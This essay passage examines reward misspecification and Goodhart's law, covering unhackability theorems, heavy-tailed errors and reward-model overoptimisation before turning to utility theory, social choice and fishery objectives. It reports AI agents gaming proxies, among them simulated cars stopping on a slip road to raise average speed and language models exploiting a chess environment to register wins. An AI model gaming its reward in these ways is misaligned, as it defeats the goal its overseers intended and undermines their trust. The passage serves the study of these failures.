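The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state) that contains an open subset. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

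The set of all stationary policies meets this condition, as do the set of policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic and the set of all policies within some fixed margin of the best proxy score. Restricting an agent to policies that do well on the proxy therefore doesn't remove the problem. The same result holds for the set of all policies that may depend on the past, though it requires a separate argument.

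A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its score is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore has its own direction of steepest improvement in the space of visit counts. Unless two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true goal, share the same direction, some small change in the visit counts raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. In an open set of policies, such a change can always be made small enough to stay within the set.

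A proxy may be impossible to hack when the robot can choose only from a finite set of policies. The set of all deterministic policies is finite, which is why the two-room proxy worked until the robot could act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

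The 2026 paper also extends the theory from wrong rewards to wrong predictions. An agent may have the right objective but plan with a model that ranks two policies in the wrong order, as could happen when an optimiser searches a climate simulator. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and finite sets offer no general guarantee against them. The paper partially addresses this by allowing some tolerance and planning only as far ahead as the model's accuracy permits.

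These theorems prove that a bad switch exists, but not that an agent will find it. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a dishwashing robot's proxy as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the standard too restrictive and bases its own definition on proxies that correlate with the true reward. The theorems still mean that nobody can certify an imperfect reward as safe for every policy an agent might learn, so safety has to come from limits on the policies or on the optimisation.

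### Why the largest errors matter most

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error. When an optimiser accepts only higher and higher scores, the result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. Enormous errors are almost impossible if the distribution is light-tailed, such as the normal, but they do occasionally occur if it is heavy-tailed, such as a power law.

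The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. True values range from 0 to 1, and the table shows how many times more likely a perfect option (true value 1) is to pass than a worthless one (true value 0). The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential errors have a rate of 2. For the power-law errors, the chance of an error above x is 1/x^2.5 when x is at least 1.

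| Score needed to pass | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 40,000 | 7.4 | 1.3 |

With normally distributed errors, a stricter threshold keeps favouring good options. With exponential errors, tightening the threshold eventually makes no difference, so further optimisation is useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, a strict threshold admits good and bad options almost equally, because nearly all the options that pass do so through huge errors. In this case, called strong Goodhart, the average true value of the accepted options rises at first, but further optimisation lowers it towards that of a random choice.

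The effect of optimisation also depends on how common exceptionally good options are. If they are more common than exceptionally large errors, a very high proxy score probably belongs to a very good option, and optimisation continues to help.

In the power-law example, choosing by the proxy is at worst as bad as choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it can be far worse than random if bad options have heavier-tailed errors than good ones. The expected true value can then fall without limit, even though the error averages zero for every option.

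A high overall correlation between proxy and goal may not make it safe to select only the top-scoring options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The chiller agent described earlier chose one combination from as many as 100,000, which is safe only if the proxy's errors have much lighter tails.

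El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of a content recommender. Their proxy underestimated how far people's tastes shift towards what they have already seen, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version with the highest proxy score achieved 986 on the goal, while the best version achieved about 56,500.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down such a system's true goal, so nobody can calculate the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default.

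The evidence for that default is weaker than the evidence that the breaking point is hard to find. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined two reward models, neural networks that score a language model's answers during training. They looked at the scores of tens of thousands of texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. One test was ambiguous, but overall the scores were consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

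If the errors did have heavy tails, the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model could fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model could very occasionally give a worthless answer that gets an enormous score. This could make its average reward arbitrarily high at almost no penalty, without making the model more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty allows usefulness to grow without limit.

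That independence probably doesn't hold in practice, and without it the tail of the error doesn't by itself determine what happens to the true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which large errors occur mainly with poor outcomes, and an error with a lighter tail drives the true value to its minimum faster. They also describe a "benign" case, with normally distributed values and errors, in which the correlation between the proxy and the true value vanishes among the top-scoring options but the expected true value keeps rising. A designer who measured only the tail, or only the correlation, could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

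### The experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed proxy. Examples of reward hacking were already well known, but Skalse and colleagues call this the first peer-reviewed work to focus on the problem. The four simulated tasks were controlling automated cars on a highway, setting Covid restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each task, the researchers wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, for a total of nine proxies. They trained agents on the proxies and measured the results with the true rewards.

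The proxies had three types of error. A proxy with the wrong weights includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with the wrong concept uses a different quantity to stand for the goal. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

| Task | Error | Proxy | True reward as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
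| Traffic | Weights | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Concept | Uses average speed for commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near a merge | Sudden fall |
| Covid | Weights | Penalises harm to health too little | No fall |
| Covid | Concept | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Weights | Counts smooth movement too little | No fall |
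| Riverraid | Concept | Penalises shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Concept | Uses health risk for cost | Fall, but not sudden |

Pan and colleagues gave the agents' networks between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters, depending on the task. The larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell suddenly when the networks reached a certain size, and the agents' behaviour changed at the same point.

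The change is clearest where a slip road joins a highway. The true reward depended on commuting time, and the proxy used average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Stopping scores well because the other cars can keep their speed. For example, if merging slows all 20 cars in the area to 18 metres per second, the average is 18. If one car stops and the other 19 travel at 20, the average is 19, but the stopped car never completes its commute.

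Capabilities other than network size also affected the true reward. More precise control lowered it in the traffic task, and better information about infections lowered it slightly in the Covid task. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table counts the same proxy as "no fall", so the total of five applies only to network size.

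Some of the losses also depend on whose goal counts as the true one. The larger Covid agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a reason. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. Their true reward fell because it was based on the expected cost to a patient with little money, and a wealthier patient might prefer the larger agent.

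In most cases the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even in agents that were hacking the proxy, so the correlation did little to reveal the hacking. Watching the trend would not have helped much either, because the sudden falls in the true reward came with little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with a smaller, trusted agent's. Some detectors scored nearly 90 per cent on some tasks, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

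Later work found a similar rise and fall with rewards learned from human judgements. Kwa and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's true performance starts to decline when training moves it too far from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes one way this could happen. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper cautions that its models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that its results might not hold for models that could.

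### Wrong scope in automated vehicles

Pan and colleagues tested only one proxy with the wrong scope, but life-cycle studies of cars provide an environmental example. *Rebound effects undermine carbon footprint reduction potential of autonomous electric vehicles* estimates that automation reduces an electric car's operating emissions by 21.2 per cent on average, because the car uses energy more efficiently. But it also estimates that, over their full life cycle, automated electric cars might emit 8 per cent more on average than non-automated ones. Emissions from manufacturing can rise by up to 40 per cent, and people are likely to travel more when cars are more convenient.

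Suppose an ordinary electric car causes 50 units of emissions in manufacturing and 50 in use (an invented split). With the full 40 per cent increase in manufacturing emissions and the average saving in use, an automated car causes 70 units in manufacturing and 39.4 in use. A score based on operating emissions improves by 21 per cent, while total emissions rise by about 9 per cent.

The extra equipment also uses energy on the road. *Life Cycle Assessment of Connected and Automated Vehicles* estimates that sensors and computers add 3 to 20 per cent to a vehicle's energy use and greenhouse gas emissions before any savings from smoother driving. Net energy use and emissions can rise or fall, depending partly on how clean the electricity is and how much power the computer needs. Manufacturers can also change the result through recycling, which could save 6.65 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent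 per vehicle, according to the study of rebound effects.

These are modelled estimates for a technology, and no AI system was gaming a reward, but they show that a proxy can be accurate within its scope and still improve while the total gets worse. Widening the driving software's objective to include manufacturing would achieve little, since the software can't change how the car was made. The wider measure matters to whoever decides whether to automate the cars.

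### Reward hacking in language models

By 2025, some language models could find loopholes in their environments without training on that task. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine. Maier and colleagues recount that models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win once they inferred that the opponent was too strong to beat legally. This fits the definition of reward hacking fairly well, because the proxy was a registered win and people wanted a fair one.

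There is less direct evidence for physical systems. The traffic, Covid and insulin agents acted only in simulators, and the chess models exploited flaws in software. The closest example is the chiller agent, which learned in a working plant to exploit a 2°F disagreement between two sensors. Any controller that acts through software and judges its results by sensor readings could find similar shortcuts. But a model can try many actions quickly and easily in software, while it can make far fewer attempts with a pump or a dam, and engineers can add mechanical limits that no program can change. Rates of reward hacking in software tasks are therefore a poor guide to rates in physical ones.

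Slow measurement may make the physical cases harder to catch. A log can reveal an illegal chess win within seconds, but a fishery manager may survey a stock only once a year. If an automated quota system changed its behaviour as suddenly as the traffic agents did, boats could fish for most of a season before a survey showed the damage.

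## Whether values can be written as one quantity to maximise

Most of the failures described so far began with a proxy that differed from the true objective, so a designer might hope to avoid them by writing down the true objective. For an optimiser, that means expressing everything people value as one number. Decision theory offers a serious argument that such a number exists, at least for one person with consistent preferences.

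### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing between gambles, such as a 60 per cent chance of one outcome and a 40 per cent chance of another. They proved that if the person's preferences meet four conditions, every outcome has a number, its utility, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The conditions, or axioms, are:

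- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

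*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains independence with two coins. Both give chocolate on tails, but one gives an apple on heads and the other a banana. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the chocolate is the same in both cases.

To see what the utility number means, suppose someone would most like a river to flow freely, would accept a small weir, and would least like the river to run dry. If the free river has a utility of 1 and the dry one 0, the weir's utility depends on which gamble between those two the person thinks exactly as good as having the weir for certain. If that gamble offers an 80 per cent chance of the free river, the weir has a utility of 0.8. A project with a 50 per cent chance of a free river, 30 per cent of a weir and 20 per cent of a dry bed has an average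 utility of 0.74, so this person would rather have the weir for certain.

The 0.8 comes from a choice about risk and doesn't mean that the weir gives 80 per cent as much pleasure. The scale is also arbitrary, since utilities of 20, 100 and 120 would describe the same preferences as 0, 0.8 and 1. One person's utilities therefore can't be compared with another's without a further assumption.

The theorem guarantees that a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences meet the axioms, but a designer still has to find it. Observing behaviour isn't enough, because different functions can explain the same choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that values apples above oranges explains this, but so does one that gives a utility of 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and is no use for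 predicting anything else.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning depends on a stronger claim, the reward hypothesis proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. This claim is stronger because the quantity to maximise must be a sum of rewards, one for each step.

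Sutton and three colleagues later argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. It reports their view that one number per step could represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

Usually the reward is also Markov, meaning it depends only on what happens at the current step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another is to take a different action in each of two states, when there are two actions to choose from.

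A simple goal can be impossible to write as a Markov reward if the state records too little. For example, a reservoir's owner may want to release water once a year, in spring or autumn, to flush the river below. If the controller's state records only the season, a Markov reward consists of four numbers: one for releasing and one for holding back in each season. The yearly rewards for releasing only in spring and only in autumn add up to the sum of all four numbers. So do the yearly rewards for releasing in both seasons and in neither. If each good policy scores 10, the two bad ones therefore total 20, and at least one of them scores 10 or more. No choice of numbers gives both good policies, and no others, the highest score.

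Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the settings they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. Fewer tasks had one when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a model of the environment. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so if an ecosystem's workings are still uncertain, its managers may not find a single reward that suits every way it might behave.

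Bowling and colleagues showed that preferences can be expressed as a Markov reward exactly when they satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. The fifth axiom requires that when the same event is placed before any two possible futures, the strength of the preference between them is multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends on the event but not on the futures. A reservoir owner violates this axiom if they consider an autumn release good when there was no spring release and bad when there was. Adding a spring release reverses the owner's preference between a future with an autumn release and one without, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a preference.

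Adding memory to the state solves the reservoir problem. If the controller also records whether it has released water this year, a reward of 1 for the first release and −1 for a second is enough. The same fix works for promises, which matter only to an agent that has some record of making them, and for some goals that involve avoiding risk. But a longer memory means more states to learn about. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) shows when a Markov reward can express three kinds of goal, including "modal" goals, which depend on what could happen as well as what does.

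Memory doesn't help when a goal breaks one of the original four axioms, as some constraints do. Suppose a hydropower company maximises electricity subject to a legal minimum for average river flow. Plan A produces 5 units of electricity and exactly meets the limit. Plan B produces 10 but falls 2 short, so the company prefers A. Plan C produces nothing and exceeds the limit by 4. Now suppose a coin toss decides between C and the company's choice of A or B. Choosing B gives an average flow 1 above the limit and an average output of 5 units, compared with 2.5 for A. The company now prefers B, which violates the independence axiom.

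Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can fall outside the reward hypothesis. The reversal may also be a reason to distrust limits on averages, since the limit here lets the company exceed it half the time. A limit on every outcome would avoid the reversal, but it would rule out any chance of a breach, however small, which conflicts with continuity.

### Goods without a common scale

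Completeness is the axiom philosophers dispute most. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must deny that options can be incommensurable.

"Incommensurable" has two meanings. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang uses it for things that share no unit of measurement. Justice and mercy have no common unit, but people can still compare examples of them. Punishing crimes proportionately does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden mercifully letting someone off a parking ticket. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method doesn't need a ready-made unit, because it builds a scale from choices between gambles. But their theorem fails if two options are incommensurable in the stronger sense, where neither is better and they aren't equally good.

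The main argument that two options can be neither equally good nor one better than the other relies on small improvements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Likewise, a council might be torn between restoring a salt marsh and rebuilding a village harbour, and still be torn after someone donates another £100 to the marsh. Two equal utilities can't represent this, because adding anything to one would break the tie.

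Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls parity, besides better, worse and equal. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she says the usual three may be enough for lengths and weights but not for values. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think values seem incommensurable because of vagueness. "Better career" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does. On that view, a designer could reasonably settle on one precise meaning and carry on maximising.

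A more practical reply, made by a commenter on *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a forum post about incommensurability and AI safety, is that every choice implies a trade-off anyway. Automated driving is an example. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes planners that score each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios. The weights affect how the car distributes risks among people, though nobody claims that they are an ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

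Refusing to rank options can also leave a decision-maker worse off. Suppose the council moves its money from the marsh to the harbour, and then to a marsh scheme slightly worse than the first, because neither switch looks like a mistake. Broome argues that a decision-maker should normally stick to a choice already made, and Chang argues that committing to an option creates new reasons to favour it. Either approach would prevent such losses without requiring the options to be ranked first.

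A consistent decision-maker will act as if it had exchange rates between goods, but people may not have had those rates before they chose. A machine that infers these rates from people's choices may therefore record noise. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that someone forced to choose between incomparable options may pick differently on different days and so look irrational to a system learning from those choices. They recommend letting people answer that they can't rank the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments in which people have incomplete preferences.

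An agent can act without a complete ranking of its options. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a justified choice need only be no worse than any alternative, which would let the council pick either project. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that this is too permissive, and that a machine should never flip a coin between options on a par but should recognise the hard choice and bring in a person. Wang thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for a choice that shapes someone's life.

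### Values too many and too fragile to list

Even a person with complete preferences might be unable to write them down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, argues that human values have no short description and that leaving out a single part could ruin the result. In his example, a powerful system that understood everything people enjoy, but not that they get bored, might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated for ever.

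In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related failure called "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the designers change the goal to making people happy, it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

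These are thought experiments, and leaving something out of an objective can be harmless, as it sometimes was with habitat on the 100-hectare estate. Yudkowsky's claim holds only if the optimiser is powerful and values depend on many things at once.

The best reply is that a machine can learn values that nobody can list. People can't write down a rule for recognising a dog either, but they can train a neural network to do it. Human language also already expresses much of what people value. LaCroix argues that reliable alignment needs something like natural language, because a limited vocabulary and a few rules of grammar can produce an unlimited number of instructions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a direct use of language in Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers state values as written principles instead of numerical weights.

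Concepts such as helpfulness are harder to learn than the appearance of a dog. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, judging whether an action was helpful means working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. Current language models can often do this for ordinary requests, which is good evidence that values aren't too complicated for a machine to represent.

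Bostrom's argument still holds despite this evidence, because a system may understand what its designers meant and still pursue the objective they wrote. Learning values helps only if the learned values become the system's objective, and even then the learned reward will have errors that a strong optimiser can exploit.

The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Sutton and David Silver, another leading reinforcement learning researcher, propose using measurements such as resting heart rate, test results and carbon dioxide levels as rewards for agents. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that their plan doesn't explain how to steer such agents reliably. Carbon dioxide readings, for example, are objective, but a controller could lower them by shutting down industry that people depend on, or by treating only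 the air around the sensor.

### Adding up people who disagree

An objective for a river or a climate has to serve many people. Suppose three towns are choosing between a dam, a fishery and a park. The first town ranks them dam, fishery, park; the second ranks them fishery, park, dam; and the third ranks them park, dam, fishery. By two votes to one, the dam beats the fishery, the fishery beats the park and the park beats the dam. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

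In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns the rankings of a finite group of people into one complete and transitive ranking of at least three options. The rule must:

- work for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- place A above B whenever everyone does;
- decide between A and B using only how people rank those two;
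- not simply follow one person's preferences whatever the others want.

No rule can do all four.

John Harsanyi, another economist, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that a planner's preferences for society do too, and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, plus a constant. This is because each person's utility for a gamble, like the planner's, is the probability-weighted average of their utilities for its outcomes, and the planner's utility can differ between two gambles only if someone else's does. If the planner also prefers whatever everyone else prefers, the weights can all be zero or positive.

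Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems are compatible because they start from different information. Arrow's theorem is about rules that use only people's rankings, which don't show how strong a preference is, and that must work for every combination of rankings. Harsanyi's theorem assumes one fixed set of preferences, including preferences about risk, from which each person's utilities can be derived. Sen later showed that adding such utilities to Arrow's framework removes the impossibility only if there is also some way to compare one person's gains with another's.

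Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how to compare one group's gains with another's. Suppose an upstream town gives a dam a utility of 1 and a park 0, while a downstream town gives the dam 0 and the park 1. With equal weights, the two plans tie. Multiplying the downstream town's numbers by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but the park then wins by 10 to 1. Someone has to decide how much each town's gains count and who belongs in the sum, including whether animals or ecosystems do.

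The assumption that the planner obeys independence is also open to question. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a planner places no value on giving people a fair chance. If two villages have an equal claim to a water right that they can't share, many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the right to the first village, but Harsanyi's planner is indifferent between these options.

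A single social objective is therefore still possible despite Arrow's result, but it must include judgements about how much each person's gains matter, which individual rankings can't supply.

### Vector rewards and Pareto fronts

A designer can postpone those judgements by using a vector reward, which gives the agent a separate number for each goal at each step, perhaps one for flood protection and another for fish habitat. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites a proof by Miura that vector Markov rewards can express more tasks than single-number ones. Bowling and colleagues note that the extra tasks must break at least one of their five axioms.

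Vectors of goal scores give only a partial ranking of plans. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results from plans that no other plan dominates, so moving from one point on it to another always means doing worse on at least one goal.

A search that maximises a weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose planners score three schemes for an estuary from 0 to 10 on flood protection and on habitat. The last three columns show each scheme's weighted total for different weights on flood protection, with the rest of the weight on habitat.

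| Scheme | Flood protection | Habitat | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 10 | 1 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Partly open | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fully open | 1 | 10 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

No scheme dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But the partly open scheme never comes first, whatever the weights. With weight w on flood protection, the barrier scores 1 + 9w and the fully open scheme scores 10 − 9w. These scores average 5.5, so at least one is always 5.5 or more, while the partly open scheme always scores 5.

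On a graph, the partly open scheme lies below the straight line joining the other two, which makes the front non-convex. If the scheme scored 6 on both goals, it would lie above the line and equal weights would select it. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) also notes that positively weighted sums find only solutions on the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by such straight lines.

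Whether the missing scheme is a real loss depends on whether planners make the choice once or many times. A coin toss between the barrier and the fully open estuary averages 5.5 on each goal, compared with 5 for the missing scheme, so mixing the extremes might be the better policy across many similar sites. At a single estuary, however, the coin toss leaves the town with either almost no habitat or almost no flood protection.

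The example also does not rule out using one number. Multiplying the two scores, as with carbon and habitat earlier, ranks the partly open scheme first, with a product of 25 compared with 10 for each of the others.

### Lexical priority

Some values don't seem to belong in a trade-off. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* gives the example of bodily needs with lethal limits. Extra food can't make up for a fatal body temperature, so an animal has to keep each need within its limits instead of maximising a total.

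One way to rank goals is by lexical priority. The agent compares options on the most important goal and looks at the next one only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by first letter before second. This breaks the continuity axiom, because if safety has priority over money, no amount of money makes up for even a tiny extra chance of an accident. Benavoli and colleagues represent such preferences with a list of utilities instead of a single number.

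Giving one goal strict priority over the others can lead to extreme choices. Suppose one flood scheme has an estimated 1.000 per cent chance of failure, and another has a 1.001 per cent chance but costs half as much and saves the estuary's fish. Strict priority for safety requires choosing the first. Real estimates almost never tie exactly, so the lower goals would hardly ever affect the decision. A milder version, which the philosopher James Griffin calls discontinuity, applies only after a certain point. For instance, somebody might set a level of flood protection that is enough for the town, beyond which any gain in habitat would outrank further protection.

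### Who chooses from the front

A Pareto front rules out schemes that are worse all round, but it doesn't rank the rest. If a fourth estuary scheme scored 10.1 for flood protection and nothing for habitat, it would be on the front too, although few people would give up the last of the habitat for a tenth of a point. In Wang's example, the choice is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and both options are Pareto optimal if cake is one of the goals. The front also looks the same whether people find two of its points equally good or can't compare them, so it doesn't show when a choice is hard.

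*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests representations that could give such a warning, including utilities expressed as ranges. If the ranges for the marsh and the harbour overlapped, the program could report that it had no clear preference. People would still have to set the ranges, and wide ranges would leave many decisions unresolved.

Wang's main practical case is the allocation of donated livers in the United States. Offering livers over a wider area reduces differences between regions but lengthens journeys, which can damage the organs. Bertsimas and colleagues used past registry data to simulate hundreds of possible rules. They compared the rules on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how ill the recipients were, and discarded any rule that did worse than another on every measure. Once officials adopt one of the remaining rules, a computer can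 rank the patients for each liver. The researchers left the choice of rule to the policy community because the simulations couldn't determine how many more deaths would be acceptable for a fairer distribution.

Wang doubts that an AI agent could take over that last step, because an agent with fixed objectives could only pick a rule arbitrarily. To choose one by deliberation, as people sometimes do, it would have to be free to change its own objectives.

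## Fisheries, nature reserves and restoration under different objectives

A fish stock shows how much the choice of objective matters. One short equation can describe how the fish multiply, and each objective then determines exactly how many to leave in the sea.

### Maximum sustainable yield

The equation is the logistic model of population growth. Let X be the stock, meaning the total weight of fish. K is the carrying capacity, the stock that the habitat supports when nobody fishes, and r is the yearly growth rate of a stock so small that its members don't compete. In one year the stock grows by:

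G(X) = rX(1 − X/K)

Suppose a fishery's carrying capacity, K, is 100,000 tonnes and its intrinsic growth rate, r, is 0.4 a year. A stock of 10,000 tonnes grows by 3,600 tonnes a year because it has few parents. A stock of 90,000 tonnes grows by the same amount because it is close to carrying capacity. A stock of 50,000 tonnes grows by 10,000 tonnes a year.

A catch can continue indefinitely only if it takes no more than the stock grows, so the largest lasting catch is the peak of G. G peaks at X = K/2, where its slope, r(1 − 2X/K), is zero. The catch there is rK/4, or 10,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 50,000 tonnes. Fishery scientists call this catch the maximum sustainable yield, or MSY.

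Taking the same catch every year can collapse a stock. If boats take 10,000 tonnes a year and a bad season cuts the stock to 45,000 tonnes, growth falls to 9,900 tonnes. The catch exceeds growth, so the stock shrinks a little faster each year until it collapses. A constant-mortality rule instead sets the catch at a fixed share of the stock, here 20 per cent. At 45,000 tonnes the catch is only 9,000, so the stock recovers. A constant-escapement rule lets boats catch everything above 50,000 tonnes and nothing below. This restores the stock sooner but can close the fishery for several years. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) reports that most US fisheries use some form of constant mortality, while escapement rules are rare except for salmon and their relatives.

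### What discounting does to the stock

MSY gives a tonne caught in a hundred years the same weight as a tonne caught now. An owner who can sell the fish and invest the money may prefer the tonne now. The classic treatment of this problem is Clark (1973), *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*. In the simplest version, harvesting costs nothing and the owner maximises the total catch, discounted at a yearly rate δ.

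One more tonne left in the sea raises each later year's growth by the slope of G. One more tonne sold and invested earns δ. The owner therefore fishes the stock down until the two are equal:

r(1 − 2X/K) = δ, so X = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the best stock is 37,500 tonnes. Fishing the stock down to that level from 50,000 tonnes brings in 12,500 tonnes at once and lowers the yearly catch by 625 tonnes for ever, a loss worth 6,250 tonnes today. Removing another 12,500 tonnes would lower the yearly catch by a further 1,875 tonnes, a loss worth 18,750 tonnes today, which is more than the catch gained.

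At a discount rate of 40 per cent, the formula gives a stock of zero. Catching 10,000 tonnes a year forever is then worth 25,000 tonnes today, while the owner can have 50,000 tonnes by catching everything now. For animals that breed slowly, the formula gives zero at much lower discount rates, and blue whales became the standard example.

Harvest costs change the answer considerably because scarce fish are harder to find. Suppose the cost of catching a tonne doubles whenever the stock halves, and equals the selling price when the stock is 20,000 tonnes. Diekert (2013) distinguishes two objectives for such a fishery, maximum economic yield and discounted profit. Maximum economic yield is the steady catch that gives the largest yearly profit, without discounting. According to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project, discounted profit is at its maximum only when the extra yearly profit from one more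 tonne in the sea, divided by the discount rate, equals the profit from catching that tonne now.

| Objective | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest lasting catch | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Discounted catch at 10%, no costs | 37,500 | 9,375 |
| Discounted catch at 40%, no costs | 0 | 0 |
| Largest yearly profit | 60,000 | 9,600 |
| Discounted profit at 10% | 52,300 | 9,980 |
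| Discounted profit at 40% | 37,000 | 9,330 |

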